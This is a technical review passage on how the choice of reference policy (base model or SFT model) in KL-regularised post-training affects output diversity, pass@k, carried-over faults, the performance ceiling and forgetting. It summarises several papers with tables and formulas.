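Researchers often cite a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, for the finding that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. More recent work traces a large loss of diversity to the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured how varied a model's stories are by asking each model for many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes. The researchers then computed the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged it over the eight attributes. Entropy is zero when every story has the same label and grows as the labels spread out.

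Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models, the larger ones wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the largest were generally the least varied. Asking an instruction-tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, raised diversity but did not close the gap with the base models. The developers had used both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so this comparison does not show which stage reduced diversity.

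Springer and colleagues could assign it in models they trained themselves. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, and gave each supervised fine-tuning on an open instruction dataset, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows the average entropy of the stories. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
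| After standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the lost diversity recovered | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone removed between 1.4 and 1.8 points of entropy at every model size. Using the SFT model as the reference would keep later training close to the entropy in the second row, so it could not restore any of the entropy lost from the first. The reversed trend with size is less clear here than in the published models, since the 2.5-billion-parameter model lost slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter one.

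The fine-tuning data seems to cause the loss of diversity. The more closely a model fitted the demonstrations, the less varied its stories became, and adding demonstrations reduced variety further. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The diversity of topics in the models' own stories followed the diversity in the training set. A developer with unusually varied demonstrations might therefore get an SFT model that, as a reference policy, preserves diversity better than the ones measured here.

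### Annotation anchoring

The third row of the table comes from a method that keeps one part of the base model's behaviour and lets the rest change. Springer and colleagues describe a response as the result of choosing what to write about and how to write it given the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning should change how the model writes, but it also changes what the model writes about, because the demonstrations cover a narrower range of subjects than the pretraining text.

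Their method begins in pretraining, where another language model labels each passage with short tags, such as its topic, its location or the people in it, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage. During supervised fine-tuning, every response also has tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns how to respond given the tags without learning to imitate the demonstrations' choice of tags. The finished model first generates tags, drawing on what it learned in pretraining, and then writes a response to fit them. One sampled story about a young woman named Amira began with tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein.

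The method had little effect on reasoning and knowledge, with average accuracy on nine tests within about 1.5 points of standard SFT's at every model size. At 2.5 billion parameters, the annotation-anchored model scored 36.4% on grade-school mathematics and the standard SFT model scored 35.4%. When the researchers skipped the annotated pretraining and used tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model's diversity was 7.06, closer to standard SFT's 6.64 than to the full method's 7.67. A developer who already has an ordinary base model would therefore have to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit.

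Annotation anchoring uses neither a KL penalty nor a frozen reference, but it shows what a base-model anchor lacks. Springer and colleagues point out that a KL penalty does not distinguish the properties worth keeping from those that training is supposed to change. In the four-response example of the previous section, most of the divergence from the base model came from learning to answer at all. A base-model anchor strong enough to preserve the model's range of subjects would also hinder learning to answer. The annotation anchoring experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much of the recovered diversity would survive reinforcement learning.

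### Narrowing that the objective asks for

Even if the reference is diverse, reinforcement learning can narrow the model further, concentrating its outputs on one or a few kinds. This is usually called mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum of the objective is often a policy with little variety, so a perfectly successful run would produce one.

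They identify two common settings in which it happens. In the first, β is small and the rewards differ slightly. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another that is equally probable under the reference becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. In the second, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps the reference's proportions among them, and rare correct answers stay rare compared with common ones.

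A popular suggestion is to reverse the order of the KL divergence, since forward KL has a reputation for covering every kind of output in the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reputation does not carry over. The optimum under a forward-KL penalty is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so their ratio is again the reference's ratio.

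To see the effect in a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model produced more often. The optimal policy would be this collapsed only if the starting model almost never produced a 2, so the training process itself probably contributed.

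Their remedy changes the rewards. Among responses that score above a threshold, the method finds the one most likely under the reference policy and gives each of the others a bonus just large enough to make it equally likely after training. In the four-response example, with the SFT anchor and β = 0.5, the rare good answer B gets a bonus of 1.24 points. With this change, many runs on the two-number task produced both answers about equally often. Results were more mixed on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B. The reverse-KL version produced an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of response, against 3.96 for a standard algorithm, but the difference was smaller than the standard error, and the method scored lower on one of the three diversity measures. If the method works as intended, the choice of anchor has much less effect on the mix of good answers, because the bonus cancels the differences in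 their probabilities under the reference policy.

Mode collapse can occur even when every response keeps some probability. In the 80:20 example above, the minority response keeps a probability of about one in a million, so users would almost never see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every possible response some probability, so does the optimum of the penalised objective, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

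Researchers blame different parts of the objective for the loss of diversity, but their accounts are compatible. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The penalty does preserve some diversity, because the optimum without it is even narrower. Slocum and colleagues object that one coefficient controls both how closely the policy follows the reference and how widely it spreads its probability, so developers cannot choose both a strong effect from the reward and a wide spread.

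A stronger KL penalty seems to preserve some diversity in practice. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the KL coefficient increased the variety of responses more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. If the reference is the SFT model, though, the gain cannot go far beyond the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning.

### Pass@k and the problems a model can still solve

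For mathematics and programming, loss of diversity has a cost that is easy to count. When software can check answers, a developer can sample many attempts and keep any that is correct, so it is enough for the model to succeed occasionally. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p in a single attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

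averaged over all the problems in a test. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem and a pass@256 of about 92%.

Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1 substantially. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can also lower pass@k when k is large, so that the base model, given enough attempts, solves more problems than the model trained from it. According to Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, they found this across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

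Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found the same narrowing on the training problems. A training run samples several attempts at each problem on every pass through the data. They counted how many problems the run had solved at least once, and compared this with how many the starting model solved in the same total number of attempts without further training. The training run was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, on an easy and a medium set of mathematics problems. Only the Qwen model is a base model in the sense used here.

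Song and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing directly from that problem. The number of distinct answers fell even on these unsolved problems, although the training objective included a KL penalty towards the starting model. Song and colleagues suggest that when the model concentrates on fewer answers to problems it can solve, the change spreads through the shared weights to problems it cannot. Their remedy keeps the same reference model and adds a reward bonus for final answers that have come up rarely.

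### Anchoring to the base model on selected problems

Zhou's account of the narrowing is similar, but he argues that it does harm mainly on one kind of problem. He sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. On problems it solves more than 60% of the time, a more decided model is better. On problems it almost never solves, narrowing loses nothing. The harm falls on what he calls boundary problems, which lie in between. The base model solves these less than 10% of the time, but often enough that 256 attempts have more than a 40% chance of including a correct one, which requires a success rate above about 0.2% per attempt.

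GRPO with groups of eight often gets no learning signal on these problems, because at a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's outputs less varied overall, and the rare correct approach can disappear before the run has sampled and rewarded it often enough. Zhou notes that the exact optimum of the penalised objective would raise the success rate on every problem the base model can ever solve, so the loss of correct approaches comes from training on a finite number of samples.

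His method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, uses the base model as an anchor only where he expects damage. The frozen base model attempts each training problem eight times. If at least one attempt is correct, the problem receives ordinary GRPO training with no KL penalty. If none is correct, training ignores the reward on that problem and applies only a penalty for moving away from the base model, estimated from the policy's own responses. The base model retries the problems every 100 updates, so one unlucky set of attempts does not permanently determine how a problem is treated. About 70% of the training problems were anchored at a given time. The base model's attempts increased the number of responses generated by about 1%.

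The rule is crude. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts include at least one success only 57% of the time, so the method often withholds useful training. It also cannot distinguish boundary problems from hopeless ones, so it anchors the model on both. Zhou accepts this because anchoring the model on a hopeless problem does little harm.

He trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics problems, three times with ordinary GRPO and three times with the anchor. On the corresponding test set, the base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 to 25.1% and left pass@256 at 68.3%. With the anchor, pass@1 was 29.0% and pass@256 was 73.0%. All three pairs of runs showed gains of similar size.

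To find out whether simpler measures would do as well, Zhou ran each of several alternatives once:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.0 | 68.4 |
| KL penalty to the base model on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| Bonus for entropy on every problem | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| Anchor on a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Selected problems left out of training | 26.7 | 70.5 |
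| GRPO stopped early, at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 |

The second row is an ordinary base-model anchor, which recovered about two points of pass@256 but lowered pass@1 by about one point. Stopping early recovered almost as much without the loss, which fits the earlier observation that a KL penalty often does little more than early stopping. Leaving out the selected problems improved both measures over plain GRPO, so some of the method's benefit comes from not training on problems that are too hard. Anchoring those problems to the base model instead of dropping them added about two more points to each measure. Zhou tried only one strength of the global penalty, and a better-tuned one might have done better.

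Zhou's results support selective anchoring better than they support the explanation for it. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and raised it slightly on MATH500, an easier test. To show that the damage falls on boundary problems, Zhou uses a separate set of 3,000 problems. He counts 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the GRPO model did not, compared with 91 with the anchor. In another table, he reports 201 problems lost across all kinds, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same problems, and he does not explain the difference. The evidence also comes from a single model and only from mathematics.

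Selective anchoring cannot teach the model anything the base model could not already do, and Zhou does not claim that it can. It also has to start early, because the penalty uses the policy's own responses and cannot bring back a rare correct approach once the policy has stopped producing it.

### When less diversity is better

Developers often want a narrower model. A base model's varied outputs include off-topic stories and wrong answers, and much of the variety that post-training removes was never useful. Slocum and colleagues found that their method for restoring diversity worked best at an intermediate setting, and that quality fell when they increased diversity too far. They suggest that noise in the preference data may be part of the reason. Labelers disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error.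 If so, exaggerating the majority's preference works like taking a vote, which can be more reliable than any one labeler.

The 70:30 example shows the same benefit for questions with one right answer. A calibrated model that samples its answer gives the likelier one 70% of the time and the other 30%, so it is right on 58% of such questions. After training shifts the split to 94.5:5.5, it is right on about 68%, but its confidence is now misleading. Someone who reads only one answer to a factual question is better off with the overconfident model, as long as they do not rely on its probabilities.

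The benefit of concentrating on the likelier answer depends on that answer being the better one. On Zhou's boundary problems the likelier answer is wrong, and concentrating on it removes the solutions that repeated sampling would have found. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model whose training favoured classical proofs and a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates. If the model has concentrated on classical proofs, it will fail however many times it is sampled.

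The argument also fails where there is no single best answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among three other policies. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time has not corrected any error, because the disagreement is real. The same applies to fiction. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor, their DPO-trained model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. Even if readers preferred that name, their preference could not justify the repetition.

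A model meant for short factual answers therefore loses little when the SFT model is the reference, and may gain from it. The case for the base model is stronger for fiction and contested questions, where supervised fine-tuning has already removed variety that people would value, and for problems where software checks many attempts. Even in these cases, a uniform KL penalty towards the base model has so far recovered only a small part of the lost variety. Methods that hold something more specific fixed, either the range of subjects or a particular set of problems, have produced larger gains.

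## Faults that each anchor carries forward

A fault in the reference policy can survive training if the reward does not penalise it. For example, if labelers cannot tell an invented date from the correct one, the optimal policy produces the two in the same proportion as the reference does. SFT models and base models have different faults, so the choice between them depends partly on which faults the reward is likely to penalise.

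### What supervised fine-tuning can damage

Developers usually have few demonstrations and train on each one several times. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfitted after one pass, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but they kept training because it improved both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. Those scores and ratings evaluate the responses the SFT model generates, whereas a KL penalty uses the probabilities it assigns to the responses the policy generates. An SFT model chosen for its good responses can therefore be a poor reference policy.

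Supervised fine-tuning makes everything in the demonstrations more likely, including the demonstrators' mistakes and habits. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. The demonstrations pushed the models hardest toward words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of reasoning aloud. The models became more accurate in mathematics, but their scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 73.9% to 54.4% for Qwen and from 78.1% to 33.5% for Llama.

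Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with DAPO did not repair the loss, and the scores afterwards were 53.9% and 31.9%. The original DAPO has no KL penalty, so the fault probably persisted because the run started from the damaged model and the mathematics problems gave little reward for recovering the lost skill. A KL penalty towards the same damaged model would have made recovery harder. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the damage from an extra round of fine-tuning on narrow data. A first round on varied demonstrations may do less harm.

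Demonstrations can also teach a model to invent facts, if they contain information it did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in a question-answering dataset. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could have answered from its earlier knowledge. Stopping early avoided much of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the unfamiliar ones. The study tested only one older model, on short factual questions. If the effect carries over to assistants, RLHF may not correct this fault in a fine-tuned anchor, because labelers often cannot check the facts.

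Another fault of the SFT model is excessive certainty. Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions dropped after each pass through the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning compares different responses to the same prompt, so a model that nearly always gives the same response has little to learn from. To see how this affects later training, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model, on the preferred responses from a preference dataset and then ran DPO. They compared standard SFT with proximal SFT, which limits how far each update can raise a token's probability. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use a language model to compare a model's answers with a fixed competitor's.

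| Supervised stage | AlpacaEval 2, before DPO | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | Arena-Hard, before DPO | Arena-Hard, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 12.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| Proximal SFT, double length | 12.0 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 30.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 11.8 | 23.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 |

The model with the lowest scores before DPO had the highest after it, and doubling the length of the proximal stage made the final result worse. Zhu, Xie and colleagues explain that standard SFT had already made the preferred responses common and the rejected ones rare, so DPO had less to learn from the contrast. The fine-tuned model was the initial policy and, if they followed the usual practice, also the reference, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two roles. It does show that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint may be the wrong one for later training.

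### What the base model gets wrong

A base model's most obvious fault is failing to answer, which a reward model penalises readily. Its other faults come from its training text, which includes abuse and popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, though the smallest model whose reinforcement learning included pretraining text was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output. These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement a base-model anchor would undo.

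The formula for the tilted policy suggests that the KL penalty might undo very little of the reward's correction of faults. Suppose the base model states a falsehood four times as often as the truth. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the two become equally likely if the truth's reward is higher by β · ln 4, or about 0.03 points, which corresponds to labelers preferring the truth in 51% of comparisons. At the optimum, the falsehood remains more common only if labelers are almost evenly split or prefer it. If they prefer it, a small β makes it more common than it was under either reference. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so a fault that is common in the reference can last longer than this calculation implies.

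Supervised fine-tuning does not reliably make a model more truthful, either. In Zhu, Xie and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 66.1 to 63.1 and raised Llama's from 55.1 to 67.1. Reinforcement learning then lowered both scores by one or two points. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not compare a base model with its first SFT version, but the results suggest that the effect of SFT on truthfulness would vary with the model and the demonstrations.

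Developers can also change the base model's faults. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of material about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved systems cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. Later training weakened these effects without removing them, so an SFT anchor would still carry some of them. If a developer has improved the base model in this way, anchoring to it partly protects the improvement from bad demonstrations. Anchoring to an ordinary base model protects whatever tendencies the web text produced. The study did not compare reference policies, so the size of the difference between the two anchors is unknown.

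### Does an SFT reference cap improvement?

A common argument against the SFT anchor is that it limits improvement by penalizing the policy for moving away from the model the developer is trying to improve. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a potential performance ceiling and give it as a reason to study the reference policy.

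The argument applies to every imperfect reference, and usually more strongly to a base model. In the four-response example, anchoring to the base model gave the lower average reward at β = 0.5. If the ceiling is the problem, the natural remedies are a weaker penalty or a better reference, and the base model is not obviously a better reference.

Cha and Cho give a version of the argument that could favour the base model. If the penalty keeps the policy near a reference that almost never produces certain good responses, the policy rarely samples them and has few chances to learn from them. When it does sample one and begins to favour it, the log-ratio in the penalty grows, and for a rare enough response the penalty outweighs any reward. Cha and Cho discuss distilled models, which tend to drop rare behaviour, and they recommend aligning the larger model before distilling it. The same reasoning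 would count against an SFT model that had lost a good kind of answer. A base model may still produce that kind of answer, but mixed in with many non-answers, so its probability for any particular good response can be just as small.

In DPO, the effect appears in the strength of the training signal. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, define

z = β · [ log( π(w)/π(l) ) − log( π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) ) ].

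The size of the update is proportional to β · σ(−z). In an ordinary run the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so z starts at zero and σ(−z) at one half. If the reference makes the preferred response 100 nats less likely than the rejected one, as it might for long texts, z reaches 100β by the time the policy makes the two equally likely. With β = 0.1, z is then 10 and the update is about a ten-thousandth of its initial size, so learning from that pair has practically stopped well before this point. With β = 0.01, z is only 1 and the update is still about half its initial size.

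Liu and colleagues measured this effect with an SFT version of Mistral-7B that gave the better response the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO with β = 0.1, it did so in 49.5% of pairs, although the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference ranked 71.8% correctly. Training had raised the better response's probability relative to the worse one's in most pairs, but often not enough to make it the more likely of the two. With smaller values of β, the better response was more likely in 60.5% of pairs (β = 0.01) and 70.4% (β = 0.005).

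### Testing the ceiling with stronger references

Liu and colleagues' study is the most direct test of the ceiling argument, though its models are now old. They trained two SFT models, the Mistral-7B version and the Llama 2-based Tulu-2-7B, on UltraFeedback, which contained about 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They measured the results with the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

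When each model served as its own reference, the best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, well below the 0.1 that both model series' developers had used in earlier DPO training. Mistral scored 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu scored 9.38 at 0.1 and 10.46 at 0.02, and degenerated at 0.005. Weakening the penalty therefore improved scores somewhat, but only within a narrow range of β.

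They then kept the initial policies and replaced the reference with a stronger model. The table gives the best score over several values of β.

| | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (SFT) | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| Reference's own score | – | – | 20.55 | 34.40 |

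A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the trained model. Mistral gained four points with a stronger Mistral model as the reference and lost about one with Llama 3. Tulu gained slightly with Llama 3 but fell below its starting score with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the trained model, perhaps through similar architecture or pretraining data. A shared vocabulary was not essential, since Tulu gained with Llama 3 even though the two divide text into tokens differently. DPO can compare the probabilities of whole responses, whereas a token-by-token penalty needs matching tokens. The compatibility explanation is plausible but lightly tested, since the experiments used only two trained models and two outside references.

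The large gain for Mistral is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Mistral scored 20.25, slightly below the reference's own 20.55, so a developer who already had that reference could have used it directly and done as well. When β is large, DPO's loss is smallest if the trained model's odds between two responses nearly match the reference's. Mistral scored 18.74 even at β = 10, which suggests much of the gain came from imitating the better reference model.

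A supplementary experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They used the Mistral model that DPO had already improved to 16.24 as the reference for a new run starting from the original SFT model. The best result was 16.75, but the other four values of β scored between 14.80 and 15.20. They selected β by its score on the benchmark itself, so a lead of half a point could easily be chance. Replacing the SFT reference with an improved version of itself therefore raised the best achievable score very little, if at all.

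When Liu and colleagues removed the reference and trained Mistral on the same preferences using only its own probabilities, it scored 12.84 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 before training. An SFT reference may limit improvement, but in this experiment removing it did more harm than keeping it.

The study did not test a pretrained base model as the reference. A base model would be compatible with the SFT model trained from it, because the two share an architecture and pretraining data, but it would also be weaker. The study does not show which of these would matter more, so it cannot support the claim that developers should replace an SFT anchor with a base anchor to avoid the ceiling.

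### The gap in correctness, and a narrower penalty

With right-or-wrong rewards, we can calculate the ceiling exactly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an ordinary KL penalty leaves the optimal policy wrong some of the time whenever the reference is imperfect. Under reverse KL, the success rate follows from Dymetman's formula for choosing β. If the reference is right with probability q, the optimal policy is right with probability

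σ( ln( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/β ),

and under forward KL with probability

( 1 − β + √( (β − 1)² + 4βq ) ) / 2.

Both formulas give a result above q and below one. The table shows some values calculated from them.

| Reference's success rate | β | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.995% | 95% |

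A weaker reference leaves a larger gap, which is another reason to doubt that a base-model anchor removes the ceiling. Under reverse KL, however, the gap almost disappears once β reaches 0.1. At the values developers commonly use, the theorem does little to explain why a model still makes mistakes. Limits of sampling and of the network itself are more likely explanations.

The gap exists because the penalty includes a charge for changing the share of correct answers. The rest of the divergence, as in the earlier split between answers and non-answers, comes from changes within each group. Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the paper's proposed method, keeps only the part for changes among the correct answers. It maximises

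Z − β · KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ ),

where Z is the policy's success rate and the plus signs mean that each distribution covers correct answers only. Raising Z costs nothing if the correct answers stay in the same proportions. For every positive β, the optimum is therefore a policy that is always right and keeps the reference's mix of correct answers. An ordinary reverse-KL penalty approaches the same policy only as β approaches zero.

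The proof assumes that a check can sort answers into right and wrong, that the reference sometimes succeeds, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. CoKL also preserves any lack of variety among the reference's correct answers. In the four-response example, it would keep the SFT model's strong bias towards A. The choice of anchor still affects the variety of correct answers as much as before, but the reference's wrong answers no longer limit the policy.

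The method first samples eight answers per problem from the reference and keeps the problems with at least one correct answer. During training, one term raises the probability of those saved correct answers. A second term lowers the probability of the policy's own correct answers by a matching amount, so that the two terms change the mix of correct answers while the reward drives the success rate. If the policy gets a problem wrong on every attempt, the second term no longer applies, and the method only raises the probability of the saved answers.

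The paper first tests CoKL on a small artificial task that satisfies the main assumptions of the proof. The task has 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each kind of input, and the reference policy puts about 10% of its probability on the correct ones. Among runs that ended with a success rate near 96%, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than forward KL, reverse KL or an entropy bonus did.

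The language-model experiments are a less direct test. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, froze a copy of each as its reference, and then trained the models for general chat, applying the penalty only to mathematics problems. Because the reward and the penalty covered different prompts, the experiments measured how much mathematics the models forgot. The mathematics columns give average accuracy on three tests, and the chat columns give the average score from a reward model.

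| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitating correct answers only | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
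| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

CoKL clearly helped the smallest model, which learned chat as well as it did without a penalty and kept most of its mathematical ability. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 4 billion parameters the average of CoKL's two scores was only 0.12 points higher than that of imitating the reference's correct answers. The paper attributes this to larger models forgetting less, which leaves less forgetting for any method to prevent. Full reverse KL did worse than no penalty at this size, but the researchers had chosen its coefficient on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the result may reflect poor tuning. The references were models trained on mathematics, so the experiments do not compare a pretrained base model with an SFT model.

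### Repairing the SFT model first

If supervised fine-tuning causes the faults, developers can change that stage and keep the SFT model as the anchor. Proximal SFT, for example, applies PPO's clipping rule to fine-tuning. It compares the model's current probability for each token of a demonstration with the probability from a recent snapshot of the model. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, which was 28% in the main experiments. The method refreshes the snapshot every few steps, so the model can still change a lot, but only gradually.

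On the mathematics demonstrations described earlier, standard SFT cut Qwen's IFEval score to 54.4% and Llama's to 33.5%, while proximal SFT left them at 73.0% and 69.8%. Average mathematics accuracy was about one point lower with proximal SFT. After reinforcement learning, the models that began with proximal SFT were about one point better at mathematics than those that began with standard SFT, and they still followed instructions well, with IFEval scores of 73.7% for Qwen and 71.0% for Llama.

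The repair is sensitive to changes in the method. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues began with a short period of standard SFT to speed up learning, IFEval scores fell to 55.1% and 33.1%, about as far as with standard SFT throughout. When they never refreshed the snapshot, Qwen stayed firmly tied to its starting point, which preserved its ability to follow instructions but kept it from learning much mathematics. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%, compared with 22.1% after standard SFT.

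Adding a KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning is a more obvious repair, but it has worked poorly by itself. Zhu, Xie and colleagues included it as a baseline, and IFEval scores fell almost as far as with standard SFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got a similarly poor result when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. The base model averaged 31.4% on three medical tests. Standard SFT raised this to 33.4%, but adding a KL penalty to the base model prevented any improvement, and the average was 31.0%.

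Anchored SFT weights each demonstration by the probability that the model already gives it, so very unlikely text has less influence. It also adds a small forward-KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, that holds the model near the pretrained base model. The weighting alone did well in mathematics but badly on the medical questions, where the model drifted far from the base model. Adding the penalty raised the medical average to 42.0%. The penalty added little in mathematics, where the average with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 examples was 28.8% for anchored SFT, 27.8% for the weighting alone and 16.7% for standard SFT.

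Anchored SFT also prepared the medical model better for reinforcement learning. DAPO reached an average of 44.1% from the anchored model, 42.3% from the base model and 40.2% from the standard SFT model, so standard SFT was worse than no supervised stage. The model was weak, with scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the tests covered only one field. Because the base model must also stay in memory, anchored SFT needed 88 gigabytes instead of 39 and took about a quarter more time. A version that trains only a small set of added weights needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5% before reinforcement learning.

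An anchored SFT model could serve as a compromise between the two usual references. It can answer questions, and its training limited how far it moved from the base model, so penalizing the policy's distance from it would also indirectly limit the policy's distance from the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues used it only as a starting point for DAPO, so its value as a reference policy is still untested.

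## Capabilities and forgetting: does a base-model anchor protect them?

RLHF can make a model worse at tasks that its base model did well. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. The older term catastrophic forgetting covers the loss of earlier abilities through any kind of training. In 2022, OpenAI tried a KL penalty that kept a small model close to its base model, which still had those abilities, but the lost scores did not fully return. Later experiments suggest one reason is that the penalty limits changes in the model's responses to the training prompts, while many of the abilities at risk involve other kinds of prompt.

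### The InstructGPT test

In their first runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks. They looked for a remedy using two of them, SQuADv2 and DROP, which both ask questions about a passage. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and DROP has questions that need counting, comparison or arithmetic. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked fairly well, but a stronger KL penalty would have been simpler.

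To test the penalty, they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without pretraining text and used GPT-3 (the base model) as the reference policy. They tried a range of values of β up to 2.0, which is 100 times their default of 0.02. Even at 2.0, neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. They concluded that the pretraining data was critical for keeping the base model's capabilities.

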